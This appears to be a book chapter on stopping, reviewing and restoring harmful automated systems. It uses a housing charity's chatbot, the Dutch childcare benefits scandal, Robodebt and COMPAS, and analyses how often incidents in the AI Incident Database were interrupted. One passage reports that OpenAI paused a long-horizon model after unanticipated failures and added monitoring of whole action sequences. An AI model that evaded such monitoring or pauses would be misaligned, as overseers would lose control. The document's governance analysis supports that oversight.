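A retired system can keep affecting people through the records, habits and injuries it leaves behind. Frimpong calls these remains *AI debris* and divides them into six kinds, each with a question for identifying it. The examples in the last column apply his questions to the charity and the employer.

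| Kind of debris | Question | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? | Tenants avoid the charity's human advisers too |
| Accountability | Can the institution name the person responsible for putting things right? | The charity and the provider send tenants to each other |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? | New advisers have never read an eviction notice |
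| Data | Do the records still contain the system's classifications? | An applicant's file still shows a low score |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | Recruiters still set aside applications with career gaps |
| Equity | Do particular people still bear harm from its past decisions? | A tenant who missed the deadline is still homeless |

Frimpong's framework is conceptual. He did not measure how often retired systems leave such debris, and he illustrates the idea with only two cases. One is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, where he concedes that he is only inferring any lasting effect on the company's recruiters. The other, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is much better documented. The six questions are a useful checklist, but Frimpong hasn't shown that every retired system leaves all six kinds of debris.

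Frimpong also proposes a decommissioning protocol with steps numbered from 0 to 12. The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system, freezes the evidence of its decisions, and documents how people used it. It then reviews incidents and near misses, and looks for each kind of debris. After that it gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes corrections, informs the public and archives the lessons. Each step specifies evidence an auditor could ask for, such as a signed authorisation or a comparison of working procedures before and after the system.

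The steps are in the wrong order for urgent harm, because redress is step 8 and the responsible officer is named at step 9, after several rounds of assessment. A tenant with fourteen days to answer a notice can't wait for an audit of the charity's workflows. The charity should name the officer on the day it stops the chatbot, and begin contacting tenants while the other reviews continue.

Frimpong acknowledges that the protocol asks organisations to collect evidence that others could use against them, so he expects few to adopt it voluntarily. He suggests that regulators and large customers require it and that the law protect honest disclosure, as it does in aviation. That protection could reasonably stop a regulator from punishing an organisation just for reporting a fault, but it shouldn't stop tenants from claiming compensation.

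### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. The model treated nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately selected families with a migration background. Frimpong, citing a parliamentary inquiry and Amnesty International, reports that officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. Some went bankrupt. The inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

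The model was only part of the cause. For years, officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Officials also targeted families without the model's help, so it would be wrong to count all 26,000 families as victims of an algorithm. These other causes also meant that withdrawing the model could not repair the damage, because the debts it had helped to create remained in force.

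Frimpong adds that youth-protection services removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, and attributes the removals to the scandal. That link is disputed. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, found in 2022 that affected families had generally faced child-protection measures no more often than similar families.

Compensation has taken longer than the model was in use. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had been paid, according to Frimpong. The state offered each recognised parent at least €30,000, then a detailed assessment for those who had lost more. The flat payment was meant to be quick, but parents had to apply and officials had to check each application. Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, compared with an early estimate of 26,000 families. The state has recognised more than half of these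 applicants as victims.

The early estimate was so inaccurate partly because the administration had no reliable list of the people it had harmed. If it had recorded each selection, the reason for it and what officials did next, it could have contacted many families itself.

### Reopening past decisions

Few laws on AI oblige an organisation to review a system's past decisions after stopping it. EU data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, but they first have to know that something went wrong. The OECD's guidance includes remedy as its sixth step, but it is voluntary. The ethical argument for a duty to review is currently stronger than the legal one, because the organisation holds the records that could reveal an error, while a tenant who lost her home may blame herself for misreading the notice.

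#### Finding the people affected

Suppose the charity's chatbot held 300 conversations a week about eviction notices for 26 weeks, with a constant serious error rate of 3%. Those 7,800 conversations would include about 234 seriously wrong answers. Reading every conversation to find them would take advisers 390 hours at three minutes each, or about ten weeks of one person's time.

If reviewers miss a third of the errors, they will overlook about 78 tenants. The charity should therefore also write to everyone who asked about a notice, tell them that the answer may have been wrong, and give them a number to call. This will worry many people who got correct advice, but that harm is small compared with losing a home. Some tenants will have left no contact details, so the charity should also put a notice on its website and inform local courts and other advice services.

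The hiring tool's victims are harder to identify because the records don't show who they are, and the employer may not know who has been ill. The employer can rerun the preserved version of the tool on the rejected applications, with career gaps and short jobs removed from the input. An applicant who now passes was probably rejected because of a gap or a short job. This method will miss anyone the tool rejected on some other sign of illness, so recruiters should also read a random sample of the remaining rejections, without seeing the tool's scores, which could influence them.

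#### What to review first

Reviewers should start with the decisions they can still change. In its last two weeks, the chatbot had about 600 conversations about eviction notices, with perhaps 18 seriously wrong answers. Two advisers could read all 600 in two days, and some of the tenants who were misinformed would still have time to reply to their landlords. Reviewers should then turn to tenants whose cases are before a court, then to those who have already lost their homes, and last to those who were only confused.

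This order puts some of the worst injuries third. The charity can partly make up for the delay by giving evicted tenants a direct phone line from the first day, while reviewers work through the urgent cases.

The employer should start with the vacancies that are still open, because it can still interview the people it wrongly rejected for them. If someone else has the job, it can offer an interview for the next suitable vacancy, or compensation. It should also delete or correct the tool's scores in applicants' files. EU data protection law generally requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it shared the data with, such as a recruitment agency that received the scores.

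An organisation that can identify the harm from its own records shouldn't wait for people to apply before compensating them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much simpler automated system, unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about 470,000 of these debts, which it could already identify from its records. The Dutch process of applications and individual checks would have made sense only for other losses that no record could show.

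#### Who pays

The deployer should pay for the review and the immediate help, then recover what it can from the provider. Tenants dealt with the charity and can't be expected to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the filter or the charity's settings. Making them wait while the two organisations settle where the fault lay would add to the harm.

This can be expensive for a small deployer. If an adviser costs $30 an hour, reading the 7,800 conversations costs $11,700. With an annual fee of $20,000, the specimen clause would limit the provider's contribution to $10,000, which would also have to cover testing and a replacement. A deployer should estimate this cost before launching a system and set money aside, insure against it or negotiate a higher limit.

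### Conditions for return

Before suspending a system, the deployer should write down the conditions for its return, while nobody yet knows how inconvenient they will be. A year later, for example, the provider might offer the charity a rebuilt function for eviction notices.

The provider should first show that it has removed the cause. If it understands the fault, it should be able to bring the wrong deadlines back by undoing the repair and remove them again by restoring it. A good test score alone is weaker evidence, because the test may have missed the conditions that produce the fault.

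A tester whom the provider neither chose nor pays should then test both the function and the preserved old version on new cases. If the old version also passes, the test is too easy.

The charity then returns the system to limited use, with advisers approving every answer. To support a claim that the system's error rate is below the advisers' own rate of 0.2%, the charity needs about 1,500 answers without a serious error, which is five weeks of conversations about notices. Reviewing them would take 75 hours of advisers' time, which is worth spending to avoid another round of missed deadlines.

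After full release, the trigger should be stricter than before. The charity could review all 300 conversations each week and use the sequential test to compare the tolerated error rate of 0.2% with an unacceptable rate of 1%. Five serious errors in the first week would meet the trigger at the usual settings, but three would be enough if the charity swaps the accepted risks of a false alarm and a miss. A function as good as the human advisers would make three or more serious errors in about one week in 43, so some false alarms are likely over a year. The charity can return to the usual settings after six months without an alarm.

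Finally, the chatbot should return to service only with written approval from a named person who does not manage its budget and who can refuse. The approval should cover one version of the system and lapse if the provider changes the model.

OpenAI followed part of this pattern with a model it trained for long tasks and used internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways existing tests had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access. OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Turning real failures into tests is worth copying, but OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so its decision to restore access is no substitute for an independent check.

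Most AI laws have no equivalent. Perez found that none of the seven instruments with binding stop requirements fully specifies what to preserve or when operation may resume. Articles 20, 26(5) and 93 of the EU AI Act set no conditions for returning a system to service, and neither does the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The staged return of Claude Fable 5 followed no published statutory standard.

Regulators that issue permits or approvals have been clearer about the conditions for returning a system to use. Examples are California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits and the FDA's rules on modified medical devices. The charity has no such regulator, so unless its policy or contract sets these conditions, the provider can declare the chatbot repaired and a busy manager can switch it back on.

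## Why harmful systems stay in use

Procedures for stopping a system are useful only if people use them. The best evidence on how often they do comes from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Perez studied the incidents it held in May 2026 and found that people had stopped the system in only about one in five.

### What Perez counted

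The database then held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently of each other. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had set beforehand or by his own reading. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nobody stopped the system.

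Private organisations withdrew the system themselves in 76 of the other 241 cases. Government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and a platform or cloud company cut the system off in 34. Built-in technical cut-offs stopped the system in only 32. In one of the private withdrawals, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist messages.

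Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone already had a switch or a legal power and did not use it. In another 506, the gap was legal or institutional: the technology existed, but nobody had the authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, the gap was technical. Technical gaps were more common than legal or institutional ones for physical harm and for *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

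| Type of harm or system | Legal or institutional gaps | Technical gaps | Legal or institutional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

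A technical gap often means that no technology could interrupt the harm as it happened. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from a bright sky, and no system at the time could have detected the danger soon enough. But Tesla could have disabled Autopilot after the crash, so a technical gap explains a first accident much better than later ones.

### How much of the result survives

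The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement was due to chance, because "no stop" was usually the right answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also reread 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

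The 80% figure is more reliable than this makes it seem. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop. But the database contains only reported harms. When an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, the news seldom reports it, so people probably stop harmful systems more often than the database shows.

The definition of a stop matters more for persistent harm. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. He coded no stop for a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child, but he counted Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, which came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The distinction is evidently hard to apply, and withdrawing a system after a first injury often prevents a second. The 80% is therefore not the share of harmful systems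 that stayed in use.

The split between legal and technical gaps is the least secure result. One coding rule counted harm from deepfakes and other generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%, and excluding them would lower it to 67%. Perez's own check reclassified only the 78 cases where the rule had settled a disagreement between the models, which gave a legal share of 68%.

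It is still safe to conclude that people seldom interrupt the AI harms recorded in the database, and that the interruptions usually come from an institution and seldom from a built-in switch. The difference between physical and other harms also remains, though it shrinks if the deepfake cases are reclassified, and Perez had not planned that comparison. The claim that authority is missing more often than technology depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

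None of this isolates harm that persists after a repair. Perez did not record whether anyone had tried to fix the system beforehand or whether the harm came back. It is also hard to classify operators that could switch off their own systems but had no duty to do so, because a stop was available but nobody had the authority to make them use it. The models' classifications differed on this in 273 cases. Most deployers are in this position, and their reasons for continuing to use their systems are easier to see in individual cases.

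### Robodebt

Perez coded Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false welfare debts, as a system that a court stopped. It had run for more than four years by then, but he counts it the same as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which ran for a day.

Australia's Department of Human Services used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to check the income of people who had claimed benefits. From July 2015, it took their yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging put their income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the thirteen in which they earned nothing, so they seemed to have hidden income. The department charged a debt to anyone who could not explain the difference.

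Officials had warnings before the scheme began. The *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) describes legal advice from 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. That year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but speed alone does not justify a method that is nearly always wrong. The proposal to ministers did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

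In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than its budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, then decided not to send it. The process went online in July 2016, and by December public criticism was intense.

In early 2017 the government made repairs. It renamed the programme, added a manual step before averaging and paused averaging in some cases for about six months. But it did not abandon averaging, and people still had to disprove their debts. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

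Several outside checks failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Canberra Times reports that the commission also thought the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting independent legal advice. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases, but each decision concerned one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

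In November 2019 the government said it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Later that month the Federal Court set aside a debt in a case that Deanna Amato brought, and in 2020 the government cancelled the rest. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. He approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021. The last individual claims should be paid by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

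The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

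Ministers and senior officials had the authority to end Robodebt at any time in those four years. Outsiders lacked either the authority to stop it or the information to see that they should. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body with the power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions. That would help outsiders get the information, but the recommendation does not mention a power to suspend a system.

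### COMPAS

COMPAS is a harder case because people still disagree about whether it does more harm than good. The tool, made by Northpointe (now equivant), scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some American courts have used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions.

*Machine Bias* (2016), by the news organisation ProPublica, examined the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The scores predicted rearrest correctly 61% of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk.

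equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that a score should mean the same for everyone, and that COMPAS was fair by this standard. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk reoffended. Both sets of figures can be right, for the same reason that Amsterdam could not make its welfare model equal on every measure. COMPAS would have set off a trigger based on wrongful high scores, but not one based on whether a score means the same for everyone.

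Eric Loomis brought the main legal challenge after a Wisconsin judge who had seen his COMPAS scores sentenced him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret. His expert testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score.

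The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS but limited its use, ProPublica reported. Judges may not let a score decide a sentence, and they must receive written warnings about its limits. The law professor Danielle Citron objected in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that the score was still a black box that defendants could not examine.

The warnings were a kind of repair, but the court ordered no check on whether they changed anyone's sentence. A judge who reads that a score may overstate the risk for some defendants does not learn by how much, or whether it overstates the risk for the defendant being sentenced.

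Keeping COMPAS in use has a serious defence. The court's list of proper uses, quoted in a report in the AI Incident Database, begins with "diverting low-risk prison-bound offenders to a non-prison alternative". Christine Remington, who argued the case for Wisconsin, told the ABA Journal that COMPAS helps the state direct limited resources where they are most useful. Judges without a score also make mistakes and have biases, and nobody can test their reasoning on thousands of past cases.

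That last argument holds only if COMPAS is better than what would replace it, and the evidence for this is mixed. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was about as accurate as people without legal training who had read a short description of each defendant. The company replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that they had misunderstood which inputs COMPAS uses and had not validated their own model on a separate sample. Even if that criticism of their model is right, it does not affect the comparison between COMPAS and people.

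The defence is strongest for decisions that keep people out of prison and weakest for decisions that lengthen a sentence. But COMPAS would still favour white defendants if courts used it only for leniency. Of the defendants who reoffended, it had rated 47.7% of the white defendants as lower risk but only 28.0% of the Black defendants, so white reoffenders would mistakenly receive leniency more often.

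Perez treats COMPAS as a typical legal gap, because courts had come to rely on it while no one was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it. A court hearing an appeal decides whether one sentence was lawful, which is a poor way to find out whether a tool works. The federal government's position was also unclear. In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder warned that risk scores might introduce bias and asked for a study, but by 2016 a Justice Department institute was encouraging their use throughout the justice system, as ProPublica noted.

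### Causes an auditor can look for

These two cases suggest several reasons why people don't act when a system keeps causing harm, but two cases are too few to show how common each reason is. An auditor can look for signs of each reason in an organisation's records, though any sign may have an innocent explanation.

| Cause | Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No named decision-maker | Minutes "note" the harm, and managers disagree about who can switch the system off | A separate policy names the person |
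| A threshold moved after the system crossed it | The limit, definition or denominator changed between a bad result and the next report | The old definition was faulty, and the organisation reports both results |
| Endless new repairs | Each repair has a delivery date but no result that would count as failure | The faults cause different injuries |
| Reliance on the supplier's account | Every figure in the file comes from the supplier or the team that runs the system | An outsider has checked a sample |
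| No working fallback | Nobody has run the service without the system in the past year | A short gap in the service would hurt nobody |
| Money or reputation already committed | The budget counts future savings, or officials drafted a public defence before they investigated | The person who decides does not answer for the budget or the publicity |

A policy that names someone to decide whether to stop a system is not enough if that person thinks someone else has already decided. The minister who oversaw the 2017 repairs to Robodebt believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue the scheme. An auditor should therefore ask the named person when they last considered stopping the system, and what would have made them stop it.

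People can move a threshold without changing its number by redefining what counts as an error. In 2017 the Department of Human Services reported that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, which the department denied. The larger problem, overlooked in this dispute, was that some of the debts in the 80% were also wrong. An auditor can apply the original definition to the newest data and see whether the system still passes. If there was no original definition, the auditor can report that as a finding.

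The people running a system find it hard to recognise a cycle of endless repairs because many of the repairs are real improvements. The 2017 changes made Robodebt easier to use, so officials could truthfully report progress. The best test is to compare the repairs with the complaints. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, had objected to income averaging and to making people disprove their debts. The minister responded to its points about how the process ran but did nothing about those two objections.

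Organisations rely on their AI suppliers partly because they lack the skills to check the systems themselves. Perez compares them with airlines, which don't build their aircraft but have their own engineers and flight data, and can call on independent accident investigators. A hospital or bank usually can't inspect the model it uses. EU law makes this worse by leaving regulated firms to judge whether many of its triggers have been met. But even a small deployer can have its own staff grade a sample of cases.

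The longer an organisation goes without a fallback, the more reasonable it becomes to say that it can't manage without the AI system, because staff who could do the work by hand leave or forget how. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an AI stoppage, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Separate rules for each sector would set the minimum. This would cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, but without the requirement people may not dare to order a stoppage.

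Money already committed may be the hardest cause to remove. The Australian government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the budget package that included Robodebt, and the Royal Commission concluded that the focus on savings meant it was "never an option to stop". The scheme continued even after it became apparent that the savings would never arrive. By then ministers had defended it in public for months, and stopping would have meant admitting that the critics were right. One remedy is to give the decision to someone who neither announced nor bought the system, and to ask whether they would buy it today.

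### Stopping a system that does more good than harm

An organisation should not stop a system every time it does harm, because useful systems do harm too, and people who lose a useful system can be hurt as badly as people whom a faulty one misleads. The people who lose a system are also harder to count. The AI Incident Database collects harm that AI causes and leaves out people who needed a system that someone had switched off, so we can't tell from Perez's figures how many of the 972 systems should have been stopped. The child whom the mall robot hit had a scrape and minor bruises, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that justified docking every robot.

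An organisation can estimate the harm from a wrongful stop before it acts. Suspending the housing charity's chatbot prevents about 8.4 seriously wrong answers a week and leaves about 1,500 conversations unanswered. If more than one in 180 of those unanswered tenants comes to equally serious harm without advice, the suspension does more harm than the chatbot. The charity won't know the actual proportion in advance, but it can telephone a sample of the tenants during the first week of the suspension and ask what happened to them.

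Perez also proposes limits on emergency orders by public authorities. An order should identify the activity to stop, give reasons and disrupt other users as little as possible. It should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. It should state the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that they are met. Those affected should get a prompt review.

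Automatic expiry is a sensible protection against a hasty order based on weak evidence. It suits persistent harm less well, because a provider whose repairs have failed could wait for the order to lapse. The burden of proof should depend on what the organisation or authority already knows. It should have to justify each extension if it acts on a first warning, but once two repairs have failed and the harm is documented, the provider should have to show that the system is safe to bring back.

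Delays can prevent some harm without stopping the system. Perez suggests a delay before certain actions become irreversible, so that a bank holds a transfer before settling it, or a deleted file stays recoverable for a time. Similarly, the Royal Commission recommended that officials not start or continue recovering a welfare debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. Under that rule, Robodebt would still have sent false demands, but people who challenged them would have kept their money until someone had checked the figures. A delay doesn't help people who don't know they can object, and it can't be used where waiting is dangerous.
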